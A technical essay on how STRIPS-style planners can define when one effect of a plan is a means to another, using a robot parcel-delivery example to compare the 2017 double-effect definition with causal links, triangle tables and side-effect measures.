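# When one effect of a plan is a means to another: definitions for STRIPS-style planners

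## How a STRIPS planner represents actions, effects and goals

In automated planning, a program called a planner takes a description of the starting situation, a list of available actions and a statement of what should be true at the end. It returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to that end. Many planners read their input in a notation named after STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971. According to the textbook chapter *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, STRIPS was the planner in Shakey, one of the first robots to use AI technology. Papers from 2026 still define planning tasks in nearly the same terms, and a "STRIPS-style" planner is any planner that works with tasks defined this way.

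A STRIPS plan lists actions but does not state what each one is for. Suppose a robot has to bring a parcel into a laboratory, and its plan includes opening the laboratory's noisy door. This action has two effects: the door is open, and there has been a noise. Most people would say that the robot used the open door to get the parcel inside and that the noise was incidental. In the usual vocabulary, the delivered parcel is the end, the open door is a means to it, and the noise is a side effect. But the plan contains only the action "open", without these labels. The question is which features of the plan make the labels correct, and whether one definition can assign them properly in every plan.

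Moral philosophy supplies one reason to define when one effect of a plan is a means to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as an unintended, merely foreseen side effect of a good result, though it would not be permissible to cause the same harm as a means to that result. In the standard illustration, two bombers kill equally many civilians. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees the deaths, while the terror bomber needs the deaths because they are supposed to break the enemy's resolve. The doctrine also requires the good to be in proportion to the harm, and plausible versions require the agent to keep the harm small. Applying the doctrine to a machine's plan requires distinguishing the harms that the plan uses from those it only causes. Govindarajulu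 and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, observed that a STRIPS-style planner already has an explicit goal but lacks a definition of one effect being used as a means to another. Explanations of plans need this definition too. Lindner and Olz, in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, discuss robots that justify their steps in sentences of the form "the robot does A in order to achieve e, which makes B possible". Such explanations usually rest on causal links, which record which action supplied which precondition. Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati, in *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies*, count those links among the ideas behind the most popular notions of explanation in classical planning. An explanation of this form can still be false, as "the robot opened the door in order to make a noise" is when the noise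 was only a side effect.

### States, actions and plans

A STRIPS planning task has four parts: a set F of facts, a set A of actions, an initial state I and a goal G. A fact is a statement that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the door is open" (door-open for short). A state is the set of facts that are true at that moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) calls this rule by its usual name, the closed-world assumption.

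Each action a comes with three sets of facts. The preconditions, pre(a), must all be true before the action can take place. The additions, add(a), are the facts that it makes true, and the deletions, del(a), are the facts that it makes false. Additions and deletions together are the action's effects. The action is applicable in a state s if every fact in pre(a) belongs to s, and carrying it out gives the new state

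s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

In words: take the old state, strike out the deletions, then put in the additions.

Papers differ on the order of those two operations. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) deletes first, as above. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) adds first, and so do Govindarajulu and Bringsjord if one reads their formula from left to right. Adding first gives (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a), which equals (s \ del(a)) ∪ (add(a) \ del(a)), although none of these papers spells this out. So the two results differ only in facts that the same action both adds and deletes, which end up true if deletion comes first and false if it comes last. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* assumes that no action has such facts, and under that assumption the order makes no difference.

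Under the update rule, a fact that the action does not mention keeps its old value. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* calls this the STRIPS assumption. In that chapter's example, a delivery robot picks up coffee, and the description of the action lists a single effect, that the robot now has coffee. The robot's location, the waiting mail and a colleague's wish for coffee all stay as they were. Such descriptions are much shorter than a table of transitions, which would need an entry for each action possible in each state. The domain has only five features but 64 states, and adding another feature, such as the charge in the robot's battery, would mean rewriting the whole table. The assumption also matters for every later definition of a means, because an effect that stays in the state until some action deletes it can help an action that comes much later.

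A sequence of actions is a plan if, starting from I, each action is applicable in the state that the previous ones have produced, and the last state contains every fact in G. Only the last state has to satisfy G, so G is what the textbook chapter calls an achievement goal. A maintenance goal, such as a wish that the robot never make a noise, must hold in every state along the way, and G cannot express it. A plan may also include actions that contribute nothing to the goal. Lindner and Olz exclude such plans by also assuming that removing any action would leave the goal unreached.

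Versions of STRIPS also differ in whether they allow negative preconditions, which require a fact to be false. *A Complete Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Planning* (2013) notes that propositional STRIPS is commonly used both with and without them. If all preconditions are positive, deleting a fact can never make another action applicable. But if an action can require that the robot's hands are *not* full, putting something down can enable it.

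### A delivery in four steps

The robot's errand can now be written as a full planning task. This example is not taken from any of the papers, and it is small enough to check by hand. At the start the robot has a key card and a parcel, so I = {has-card, has-parcel}. The goal is for the parcel to be in the laboratory and the lights to be off, so G = {parcel-in-lab, lights-off}. Four actions are available.

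| Action | Preconditions | Additions | Deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNLOCK | has-card | door-unlocked | none |
| OPEN | door-unlocked | door-open, noise | none |
| CARRY | door-open, has-parcel | parcel-in-lab | has-parcel |
| DIM | none | lights-off | none |

The plan is UNLOCK, OPEN, CARRY, DIM, in that order. Applying the update rule four times gives these states:

| State | After | Facts that are true |
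| --- | --- | --- |
| s0 | (start) | has-card, has-parcel |
| s1 | UNLOCK | has-card, has-parcel, door-unlocked |
| s2 | OPEN | has-card, has-parcel, door-unlocked, door-open, noise |
| s3 | CARRY | has-card, door-unlocked, door-open, noise, parcel-in-lab |
| s4 | DIM | has-card, door-unlocked, door-open, noise, parcel-in-lab, lights-off |

Every action is applicable in the state where it is executed. UNLOCK requires has-card, which is in s0. OPEN requires door-unlocked, which is in s1. CARRY requires door-open and has-parcel, which are both in s2. DIM has no preconditions. Both goal facts are in s4, so the sequence is a plan.

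The noise fact still holds in s4 because no action in the task deletes it. A real noise would have died away by then, so the fact is best read as "a noise has sounded". The card persists too, since unlocking the door does not use it up. The plan deletes only one fact, has-parcel.

Door-open and noise are both false in s0 and s1, and both true in s2, s3 and s4. The same action produces them, nothing removes either, and neither is a goal fact, so a definition based only on the sequence of states cannot tell them apart. They differ only in the descriptions of the actions, where door-open is a precondition of CARRY and noise is not a precondition of any action. Any workable definition has to use those descriptions, and the rival proposals differ mainly in how they do it.

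The effects of this plan are fairly easy to sort by intuition. The two ends are parcel-in-lab and lights-off. The means are door-unlocked, which made it possible to open the door, and door-open, which made it possible to carry the parcel in. The noise is a side effect. Formally, so is the robot's no longer having the parcel, because the goal doesn't include it and no later action requires it, although it is hard to picture the delivery without it. The key card is not an effect, because it was there from the start.

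DIM has no preconditions, so it could run at any point in the plan without changing the final state. The other three actions can only run in the order given. The four steps therefore have four valid orderings, and a planner that prints DIM last could equally have printed it earlier. An open door does not help turn the lights off, so a definition that makes door-open a means to lights-off is wrong.

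### Variables with several values, and events outside the plan

Some of the work on means and ends uses a relative of STRIPS called SAS+, which goes back to Christer Bäckström and Bernhard Nebel in the 1990s. Instead of true-or-false facts, SAS+ has variables, each of which takes exactly one value from a finite list, and a fact is a variable together with a value. In *SAS+ Planning as Satisfiability* (2014), the goal fixes the values of some of the variables. In the delivery task, a variable for the parcel could have the values *with-robot* and *in-lab*. CARRY would set it to *in-lab*, and *with-robot* would then cease to hold. In STRIPS, the modeller has to delete *with-robot* explicitly, or the parcel will be in both places at once. SAS+ differs from STRIPS mostly in convenience. *A Complete Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Planning* treats propositional STRIPS as the special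 case of SAS+ in which variables have two values, and *Loosely Coupled Formulations for Automated Planning* (2011) describes a translator that turns propositional tasks into SAS+ ones. The planner in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) represents tasks internally in an extension of SAS+.

In a plain STRIPS task, only the agent's actions change the state, but a runaway trolley keeps moving whatever the bystander decides. To model such cases, *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) adds exogenous events, called exogenous actions in the paper, to SAS+. Each event has a set of time points and occurs automatically at those points if its precondition holds. The state after each step of the plan results from the agent's action followed by any events due at that time. In the paper's trolley model, the agent has one real action, pulling a lever. The event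 *advance* occurs at times 1 and 2. The first time, it moves the trolley onto the track that the lever selects, and the second time, it kills whoever is on that track. Its effects depend on the state in which it occurs, which is another addition to plain STRIPS. The plan that saves five people consists of a single pull, so the death it brings about is an effect of *advance* rather than of any action in the plan.

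### Means-ends analysis and the finished plan

Planning research already uses the words "means" and "ends" in a different sense from this report, in the name of a search strategy called means-ends analysis. STRIPS took the strategy from the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957. Newell explained in a RAND memorandum that the program was meant to explore both the general mechanisms of problem-solving and how humans solve problems. In means-ends analysis, the planner compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between them and looks for an action that would remove it. If that action is not yet applicable, its missing preconditions become new goals, and the planner repeats the procedure for them.

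On the delivery task, the search would run roughly as follows. In s0, parcel-in-lab is missing, and only CARRY adds it. CARRY requires door-open, which is also missing and which only OPEN adds. OPEN requires door-unlocked, which leads to UNLOCK, and UNLOCK is immediately applicable. The missing lights-off leads separately to DIM. The search never looks for an action that would make a noise. A log of the search would record that OPEN was added to achieve door-open, and such a log may seem enough to define what the robot used as a means.

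Other planners can find the same plan without producing such a log. A forward search starts from s0, tries each applicable action, then each action applicable after that, and stops when it reaches a state that contains the goal. It can return UNLOCK, OPEN, CARRY, DIM without setting door-open as a subgoal. If the relation between means and ends depended on the search history, the open door would be a means when one program found the plan but not when the other did, although the two robots would do exactly the same things for the same goal. Even where a log exists, it can mislead. A search may add an action for one of its effects and then add another step that supplies that effect anyway, while the plan actually needs the first action for a different effect.

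There may still be a sense in which only the first program *intended* the door to be open, but that is a claim about the program that made the plan. Whether the open door helps to bring the parcel into the laboratory depends on the plan itself, and a definition of this relation can use only the order of the steps, the descriptions of the actions, and the goal.

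## The 2017 definition: a precondition of an earlier action

The definition Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed for STRIPS-style planners stays within these limits. It uses the order of the steps and the actions' preconditions and additions, and does not need the goal.

They wanted it for a checking program. Having written the doctrine of double effect in a formal logic, they hoped to test existing AI systems against it as well as build new ones around it. Such a test has to know what a system intends and which actions the system may not take. In their view a planner's explicit goal trivially meets the first requirement, and a ranking of the available actions from forbidden to obligatory would meet the second. That left the doctrine's clause about means. Their logic already had an operator for "means", which works by removing the objects involved in an effect, but they gave planners a simpler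 definition. An effect e1 counts as a means to an effect e2 if there are two actions a1 and a2 such that

e1 ∈ pre(a1), e2 ∈ add(a2), and a1 comes before a2 in the plan.

The formula requires that some action a1 needs e1 and a later action a2 produces e2. It does not require a1 to contribute anything to a2, and it places no condition on where e1 came from.

In their abstract, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe the application to planners as preliminary work, meant to show that such checks are feasible. Their definition is one sentence long, and they offer it as one possible approach. They ran their trolley simulations with the logical operator and report none for the planner version. Still, the definition is precise enough to apply, and it has the same form in the preprint and in the proceedings of the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

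### The pairs in the delivery plan

The lists and counts below come from applying the definition literally to the plan UNLOCK, OPEN, CARRY, DIM. The paper doesn't apply it to any plan.

"Before" has two readings. On the strict reading, which is the natural one, a1 and a2 are different steps. The inclusive reading also allows them to be the same step. The strict pairs match each precondition of an action with each fact that later actions add. UNLOCK requires has-card, and later actions add door-open, noise, parcel-in-lab and lights-off, which makes four pairs. OPEN requires door-unlocked, and the two actions after it add one fact each, which makes two pairs. CARRY has two preconditions and only DIM follows it, which makes two more. DIM has no preconditions, so it gives no pairs.

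| e1 | Required by | e2 on the strict reading | Further e2 on the inclusive reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| has-card | UNLOCK | door-open, noise, parcel-in-lab, lights-off | door-unlocked |
| door-unlocked | OPEN | parcel-in-lab, lights-off | door-open, noise |
| door-open | CARRY | lights-off | parcel-in-lab |
| has-parcel | CARRY | lights-off | parcel-in-lab |

The strict reading gives 8 pairs and the inclusive reading gives 13. The only clearly right pair among the 8 is door-unlocked as a means to parcel-in-lab.

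### Where the pairs go wrong

The strict list is missing the most obvious pair, the open door as a means to getting the parcel into the laboratory. CARRY both requires door-open and adds parcel-in-lab, so there is no earlier a1 and later a2. The same thing happens whenever the action that uses an effect also produces the end, which is usually how a plan reaches its goal.

On the strict reading, the definition does not serve its purpose in the terror bomber case, the standard example of harm used as a means. A toy model of the case, not taken from the paper, has two steps. BOMB has no preconditions and adds civilians-dead. ACCEPT-SURRENDER requires civilians-dead and adds war-over. The strict reading yields no pairs for this plan, so a checker would find no harm used as a means. If the bomber then adds a final step, SEND-AID, which has no preconditions and adds food-delivered, the strict reading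 yields one pair, with civilians-dead as a means to food-delivered. The checker would now flag the plan, but for the wrong reason, because SEND-AID does not depend on civilians-dead.

The inclusive reading fixes this by pairing civilians-dead with war-over and door-open with parcel-in-lab. But it keeps every strict pair, including the four that end in lights-off. Both readings therefore count the key card, the unlocked door, the open door and the robot's having the parcel as means to turning off the lights. These four have nothing to do with the lights and are counted because DIM happens to come last.

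Moving DIM to another of its possible positions changes the count:

| Position of DIM | Strict pairs | Inclusive pairs | Pairs ending in lights-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Second | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Third | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Last | 8 | 13 | 4 |

Yet the robot uses the door for the same thing in all four orderings, so the definition partly measures how the planner happened to order steps that don't depend on each other. A planner could also satisfy a checker built on this definition just by reordering those steps. Suppose an open door is a harm, because the laboratory must stay cold, and lights-off is the plan's only good effect. If DIM comes last, the checker rejects the plan for using a harm to achieve something good. If DIM comes first, the checker accepts the plan, although the door still opens and is irrelevant to the lights in both cases.

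Other pairs begin with facts that the plan did not bring about. The robot had the key card and the parcel from the start, and these two facts begin 5 of the 8 strict pairs and 7 of the 13 inclusive ones. They are included because the paper treats a state as a set of formulas and calls each formula in it an "effect". This is harmless in a parcel delivery, but it causes a problem for a first-aid robot whose action TREAT requires patient-injured and adds patient-stable. On the inclusive reading, the injury is a means to the patient's recovery, and since an injury is bad, a checker would reject the treatment. But double effect is about harms that the agent causes, and the patient was injured before the robot arrived.

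Deletions appear in the update rule but not in the definition. This causes a minor problem when one action both adds and deletes a fact. The paper's rule adds before it deletes, so the fact never becomes true, yet the definition still allows other facts to be means to it. A more serious problem is that e2 can never be a deletion. If a sprinkler's water puts out a fire, the wet floor may be a means to the fire's being out, but this fits the definition only if the modeller wrote "fire-out" as an addition and not "fire" as a deletion. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic allows for this case. They mention four versions of its means operator, covering the combinations of facts that hold and facts that don't, but the planner definition corresponds to only one of them.

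### The objection from Freiburg

Lindner and colleagues objected in 2019 that the definition ignores both that different actions in a plan can serve different parts of the goal and that combinations of actions can be causes.

The pair of door-open and lights-off illustrates the first objection. Lindner and colleagues gave another example in the 2018 workshop version of the paper. A robot must make sure that both Bob and Alice have tea. It announces tea time, which makes both of them want tea, then serves Bob, then serves Alice. It can serve someone only if that person wants tea. Bob's wanting tea is therefore a precondition of serving Bob, which happens before serving Alice, so under the 2017 definition Bob's wanting tea is a means to Alice's having tea.

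The example is worse for the definition than its original discussion shows. Announcing tea has no preconditions, and nothing comes after serving Alice, so on the strict reading the only pair is Bob's desire and Alice's tea. Both correct pairs, which match each person's desire with their own tea, are missing because the desire is a precondition of the same serving action that has the tea as its effect. If the robot serves Alice first, the only pair is Alice's desire and Bob's tea. The inclusive reading gives three pairs, two correct and one false.

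Lindner and colleagues concluded that a definition has to be counterfactual, so that Bob's desire counts as a means to Alice's tea only if she would have gone without tea had the announcement not produced that desire. The tea example shows that order is not enough, but it is less clear that the example requires a counterfactual definition. One could also exclude the false pair by noticing that serving Bob produces nothing that serving Alice requires.

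The second objection is harder to match to a case where the 2017 definition gives the wrong answer. For combined causes, Lindner and colleagues discuss a room lit by both an electric lamp and a candle, where the goal is for an object in the room to be visible. The object stays visible unless the light from both is removed. They use the case to explain why their own test has to consider sets of effects, but they do not apply the 2017 definition to it.

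To do so, one has to turn the seeing into an action, since in their description the object becomes visible once there is light. Let SWITCH and CANDLE each add room-lit, and let LOOK require room-lit and add object-visible. The plan is SWITCH, CANDLE, LOOK. The strict reading gives no pairs, for the same reason as with CARRY. The inclusive reading correctly gives one pair, room-lit as a means to object-visible. So two sources of light do not by themselves make the definition give a wrong answer, and the definition avoids a difficulty that a simple removal test has.

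The definition relates one fact to another but does not connect e1 to the step that produced it. The pair (room-lit, object-visible) is therefore the same whether the robot lit the candle in order to see, or the lamp was enough and the candle was for decoration. This objection is fair if one expects the definition to identify which steps brought about the later effect. As an objection to which facts the definition counts as means, it is much weaker than the tea example.

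### What survives, and what a repair needs

The definition correctly excludes noise as a means. Noise is not a precondition of any action, so it can never be e1, on either reading and in any order of the steps. Without the precondition requirement, e1 could be any addition of an earlier action, and the delivery plan would have nine pairs, one of which would make the noise a means to delivering the parcel. The definition thus distinguishes door-open from noise, which the sequence of states could not do. It does this using the planner's own model of the actions, so nobody has to label effects as means or side effects beforehand.

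Although the paper does not make this point, the inclusive reading does not leave out any genuine means in plain STRIPS with positive preconditions, though it may list too many pairs. In this setting, a fact can affect what happens later only by satisfying a precondition of some action. So if e1 helps to bring about a later addition e2, some action must require e1, and that action either adds e2 itself or contributes to a chain of later actions that ends with one that adds e2. The inclusive reading lists the pair in both cases. A moral checker that used this reading would reject some innocent plans but would not overlook a harm that the plan used, which is the safer kind of error. The strict reading does not guarantee that such harms are caught, as the terror bomber example shows.

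It is also quick to compute. A plan with n steps has n(n+1)/2 pairs of steps to compare, counting each step's pairing with itself, which is 10 for the delivery and 5,050 for a plan of a hundred steps. By contrast, Lindner and colleagues proved that checking a plan for instrumental harm under their own definition is co-NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on all large plans.

The planner definition does not seem to have changed since. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) restates the clause about means, but makes a moral change rather than a technical one. It allows an agent to use a bad effect as a means if the agent knows that the effect is confined to itself, which makes room for self-sacrifice. The paper also calls for a reasoning program for ethics to have a built-in way of handling causation, but gives no new definition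 for plans. *Spectra* (Rozek and Bringsjord, 2024) returns to planning with a different aim, describing a STRIPS-inspired planner built on automated reasoning for agents that have to deal with uncertainty and the beliefs of others.

A minimal repair can start from the 13 inclusive pairs, since the strict list lacks the most important pair, and then require that some earlier action in the plan added e1. This requirement removes the 7 pairs that begin with the key card or the parcel, leaving 6. It also excludes the treated patient's injury.

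Two of the 6 pairs still end in lights-off. To remove them, the definition must require a1 and a2 to be connected. They are connected if they are the same action, or if a chain of actions, in plan order, leads from a1 to a2 and each adds a fact that the next one in the chain requires. CARRY adds parcel-in-lab, which DIM does not require, so no chain leads from the door to the lights, wherever DIM stands in the plan. In the four remaining pairs, door-unlocked is a means to door-open, noise and parcel-in-lab, and door-open is a means to parcel-in-lab.

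The pair of door-unlocked and noise may look odd, because nobody unlocked the door to make a noise. It is true as a causal claim, since without the unlocking there would have been no opening and no noise. If a fact should count as a means only to something the plan is for, e2 has to be a goal fact, as Lindner and colleagues require in their own definition. That leaves the two pairs most people would have named at the outset, in which the unlocked door and the open door are each a means to the delivery.

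The repair works here because only one action produces each fact in the delivery, and no action undoes a fact that a later one needs. In the lamp and candle example, two earlier actions added room-lit, so the definition would have to settle which of them LOOK relied on. If one step between OPEN and CARRY closed the door and another reopened it, the first opening would still satisfy the repaired definition, even though the second opening let the parcel through.

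## Causal links: which action supplied which precondition

The repaired definition fails on the reopened door because it accepts any earlier action that added the fact. Planning researchers use a more exact record, the *causal link*. Lindner and Olz define it as a triple (A, e, B) that meets four conditions: action A comes before action B in the plan, e is an effect of A, e is a precondition of B, and no action between A and B undoes e. They call A the producer and B the consumer.

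The last condition gives deletions a role, which they lacked in the 2017 definition. In the plan UNLOCK, OPEN, CLOSE, OPEN, CARRY, DIM, suppose CLOSE has no preconditions and deletes door-open. Both OPEN steps add door-open, which CARRY requires, but CLOSE deletes it after the first, so only the second OPEN has a link to CARRY. Since the same fact can be useless when one step produces it and useful when another does, a definition built on links has to be about the effect of a particular step. CARRY can delete has-parcel, a fact it uses, without breaking the link that supplies it, because only actions between the producer and consumer can break a link.

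Lindner and Olz use two special links, one for preconditions that hold from the start and one for goal facts, which need not be preconditions of any action. (Init, e, B) means that e is true in the initial state and stays true until B, which requires it. (A, e, Goal) means that e is a goal fact, that A produces it, and that nothing undoes it afterwards.

### From the triangle table to protected links

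Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, already recorded which action supplied which precondition, though in a table and not as triples. While their robot carried out a STRIPS plan, a program called PLANEX had to determine at each step whether the plan was still on course and which part to run next. For this they wanted a storage format that would separate an action's important effects from its side effects and show why the plan needed the important ones.

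Their *triangle table* has a column for each action, a row for each action and a last row for the goal. Each column lists what its action added, row by row, for as long as no later action has deleted it. An extra column on the left holds the initial facts that the plan relies on. In each row, marks pick out the facts that satisfy the preconditions of that row's action, or the goal. This is the table for the delivery plan, worked out here by their rules, with the marked facts in bold:

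| | Start | UNLOCK | OPEN | CARRY | DIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNLOCK | **has-card** | | | | |
| OPEN | | **door-unlocked** | | | |
| CARRY | **has-parcel** | door-unlocked | **door-open**, noise | | |
| DIM | | door-unlocked | door-open, noise | parcel-in-lab | |
| Goal | | door-unlocked | door-open, noise | **parcel-in-lab** | **lights-off** |

Each of the six bold entries is a causal link between the producer at the head of its column and the consumer at the start of its row. Noise appears in three rows but is never bold. If a CLOSE step came between OPEN and CARRY, door-open would disappear from OPEN's column below that point, and CARRY's row would have no bold entry in that column.

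The example in the 1972 paper also has a side effect. A robot in room R1 has to get a box from room R2 into R1, so it goes through the door and pushes the box back. The push brings the robot back too, so the last row of the table lists both as being in R1. Only the box's position is marked, because the goal does not mention the robot.

PLANEX handled unexpected events by using the marks to find the shortest remainder of the plan that could still succeed from the current state. On the delivery, the remainder CARRY, DIM needs has-parcel and door-open, the marked facts that those two steps use but do not supply. If the door is already open when the robot arrives, PLANEX would skip UNLOCK and OPEN. If OPEN makes a noise but the door stays shut, it would run OPEN again. If the door opens silently, it would go on to CARRY, because no remainder depends on the noise.

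STRIPS also stored plans for reuse, and a new task might need only part of what a stored plan achieved. To trim the plan, Fikes and colleagues mark the wanted facts and scan the columns from right to left. When a column has no marks, its action supplies nothing the trimmed plan needs. The algorithm drops that action and erases the marks in its row, since its preconditions no longer matter. In their example, this reduces a seven-step plan to three steps. For the delivery plan, with lights-off as the only wanted fact, the scan would drop CARRY, then OPEN, then UNLOCK, and leave only DIM. So the table gives the right answer about the door and the lights, which the 2017 definition gets wrong when DIM comes last.

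In the original 1972 system, preconditions are logical formulas, and the marks record the facts that STRIPS used to prove them. If a precondition has the form "p or q" and both are true, the marks depend on which proof the program found. This problem doesn't arise in plain STRIPS, where each precondition is a single fact.

A finished plan only needs to record its causal links, but a planner that is still adding steps also has to protect them, because each new step might undo a fact that an earlier step produced for a later one. Polyak and Tate (1998), in *Rationale in planning*, trace work on this problem to Gerald Sussman's early 1970s program HACKER, which treated the undoing of such a fact as a "protection violation" and identified its cause.

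A planner that protects effects must distinguish those that a later step needs from those that no step needs. Earl Sacerdoti's planner NOAH (1975) left steps unordered until an ordering was needed, but *Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) reports that it could not make this distinction. When NOAH inserted a step to achieve a later step's precondition, it kept all of the inserted step's effects true until the later step, so it could fail on tasks that had solutions. In a variant of the delivery example that is not from Tate's paper, CARRY also requires the corridor to be quiet. Some action between OPEN and CARRY must then end the noise, but a planner that protects the noise along with the open door will never allow that action.

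Tate's planner NONLIN kept a table that he called the goal structure. Each entry named a condition, the step that needed it and the steps that could supply it. In his house-building example, one entry records that the scaffolding must be up at step 6 and that step 4 puts it up. The period from step 4 to step 6 is the condition's *range*. If another step would take the scaffolding down during that range, NONLIN moved that step outside it. NONLIN ignored clashes over effects that no step needed. The family tree of planners in Hendler, Tate and Drummond's *AI Planning* (1990) lists goal structure as one of NONLIN's contributions.

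The triple became standard with McAllester and Rosenblitt's *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (1991). Their algorithm, SNLP, is a version of NONLIN's procedure for actions without variables. McAllester says in *Course Notes on Nonlinear Planning* (1995) that he first presented the algorithm in his teaching notes at MIT. A planner of this kind picks a precondition that nothing supplies yet, chooses a step that supplies it, and records the link. It then looks for steps that might delete the linked fact between producer and consumer, and orders each of them before the producer or after the consumer. "Systematic" means that the search never examines the same partial plan twice. When every precondition has a link and no step threatens a link, any order that respects the constraints is a working plan, so the links also serve as a proof that the plan works.

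### Recovering the links from a finished plan

A planner like SNLP can return its causal links with the plan. A forward search produces none, but one can work them out afterwards. For each precondition of each action, and for each goal fact, Lindner and Olz's procedure goes backwards through the plan and stops at the first action that has the fact among its effects. That action is the producer. If there is no such action, the fact comes from the initial state.

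On UNLOCK, OPEN, CARRY, DIM, the walks go as follows:

| Fact | Needed by | Actions passed over | Link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| has-card | UNLOCK | none | (Init, has-card, UNLOCK) |
| door-unlocked | OPEN | none | (UNLOCK, door-unlocked, OPEN) |
| door-open | CARRY | none | (OPEN, door-open, CARRY) |
| has-parcel | CARRY | OPEN, UNLOCK | (Init, has-parcel, CARRY) |
| parcel-in-lab | Goal | DIM | (CARRY, parcel-in-lab, Goal) |
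| lights-off | Goal | none | (DIM, lights-off, Goal) |

The six causal links are the bold entries in the triangle table. Moving DIM to any of its other three positions leaves all six unchanged, because DIM doesn't supply or delete anything that another action needs. The pairs under the 2017 definition did change with DIM's position.

The definition of a link mentions deletions, but the procedure does not check for them because the check is unnecessary when the plan is valid. Suppose the walk back from B stops at A, and some action between them deletes e. No action between A and B adds e again, or the walk would have stopped there. Then e would be false when B is executed, so B would not be applicable and the sequence would not be a plan. The same argument covers facts from the initial state and goal facts. If the sequence fails partway, the walk could report a link that does not exist.

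Each walk visits each earlier action at most once, so the procedure stays fast on long plans. Lindner and Olz list this as one of the advantages of causal links.

### Means as chains of links

The following definition uses only the causal links from these papers, but the definition itself is not from any of them. Let e1 be an effect of an action A in the plan.

- e1 *contributes to* e2 if a chain of links leads from A to an action that produces e2. The first link in the chain must carry e1, and each further link must start at the action where the previous one ended. A single link is enough.
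- The plan uses e1 *as a means to* e2 if e1 contributes to e2 and, in addition, e2 is an end or contributes to one.

A *side effect* is an effect that is neither an end nor a means to one. An effect is an end only if it has a causal link to Goal, so if a plan achieves a goal fact, deletes it and achieves it again, only the last achievement counts as an end. Since A must be an action, facts from the initial state are never means, as in the repaired 2017 definition.

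In the delivery plan, "contributes to" holds for the same four pairs as the repaired 2017 definition. The further condition on means excludes the pair (door-unlocked, noise), because the noise is neither a goal fact nor the start of any link. In the remaining three pairs, the unlocked door is a means to the open door and to the delivery, and the open door is a means to the delivery.

The noise starts no chain, so it comes out as a side effect. So does the robot's no longer having the parcel.

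The definition also works in the cases where the strict 2017 reading failed. In the tea example, links connect each person's wanting tea only to the action that serves that person, whichever of them the robot serves first. In the terror bomber plan, civilians-dead has a link to ACCEPT-SURRENDER, which produces war-over, so the plan uses the deaths as a means to ending the war. If BOMB also destroyed a factory, and ACCEPT-SURRENDER required factory-destroyed instead of civilians-dead, no link would start from the deaths and they would be a side effect.

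A modeller can still get a wrong answer from the definition by describing the actions poorly. Links depend on the preconditions as written, so if ACCEPT-SURRENDER had no preconditions and only added war-over, the deaths in the terror bombing would start no link either and would not count as a means. Chaining is also less reliable once actions can require a fact to be false, because links can then carry deletions. For this reason, the refilled fridge example in the section on deletions and repairs has a chain that leads to an absurd conclusion.

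### A wider sense of "side effect"

Work on planners that avoid unrequested changes uses "side effect" more broadly. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, Klassen and McIlraith worry that people state goals incompletely. A robot may break a vase because nobody told it not to. They therefore prefer plans that leave the world close to how it was, so they need to count everything the plan changed without instruction.

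In their definition for STRIPS, a fact is a side effect if it is true in the final state but was not true initially and is not in the goal. If a fact was true initially and is false at the end, its being false is a side effect. The definition uses only the initial state, the final state and the goal, and does not look at preconditions at all. Applied to the delivery, it gives four side effects, while the chain definition gives two:

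| Change in the delivery plan | By chains of links | By Klassen and McIlraith's definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| door-unlocked | means | side effect |
| door-open | means | side effect |
| noise | side effect | side effect |
| has-parcel becomes false | side effect | side effect |

Klassen and McIlraith recognize the difference, noting that side effects in their sense are often causally necessary for reaching the goal by a particular plan. They also distinguish *necessary* side effects, which occur in every plan that reaches the goal, from discretionary ones. All four changes in the table are necessary in this sense, because the robot can't deliver the parcel without unlocking and opening the door, and no available action reverses any of the changes. The noise is therefore unavoidable even though it is not a means.

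A planner that minimises side effects in the wide sense may add steps that the goal does not require. If the delivery robot has the CLOSE action from earlier, running it after CARRY reduces the count from four to three, because door-open is no longer true at the end. The open door is still a means to the delivery by the chain definition, because the parcel went through it before it closed. Klassen and McIlraith describe a related gap in a final-state count, where someone who goes shopping, leaves the house unlocked and locks it on returning has changed nothing by the end. For such cases they offer a second measure that adds up the distance from the initial state after every step.

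They also define negative side effects on other agents. A plan has one if another agent could have reached a goal before the plan and cannot reach it afterwards. In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, so a beaver can no longer reach the tree it wants. Whether the truck used the oil for anything doesn't affect the definition, and shouldn't for their purpose.

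The choice of definition matters for double effect. By the wide definition, the civilians' deaths are a side effect in both bombings, because neither goal includes them. A checker that applied the doctrine using this literature's definition of "side effect" would treat the terror bomber like the tactical one.

### Two producers of one fact

In the delivery, each fact has one producer. Lindner and Olz give a simple case in which a fact has two. A guest orders coffee with water, and the robot's goal has three facts: a drink is served, coffee is served and water is served. Serving coffee achieves "coffee is served", serving water achieves "water is served", and each action also achieves "a drink is served". Both actions therefore satisfy all the conditions for a link that carries "a drink is served" to the goal.

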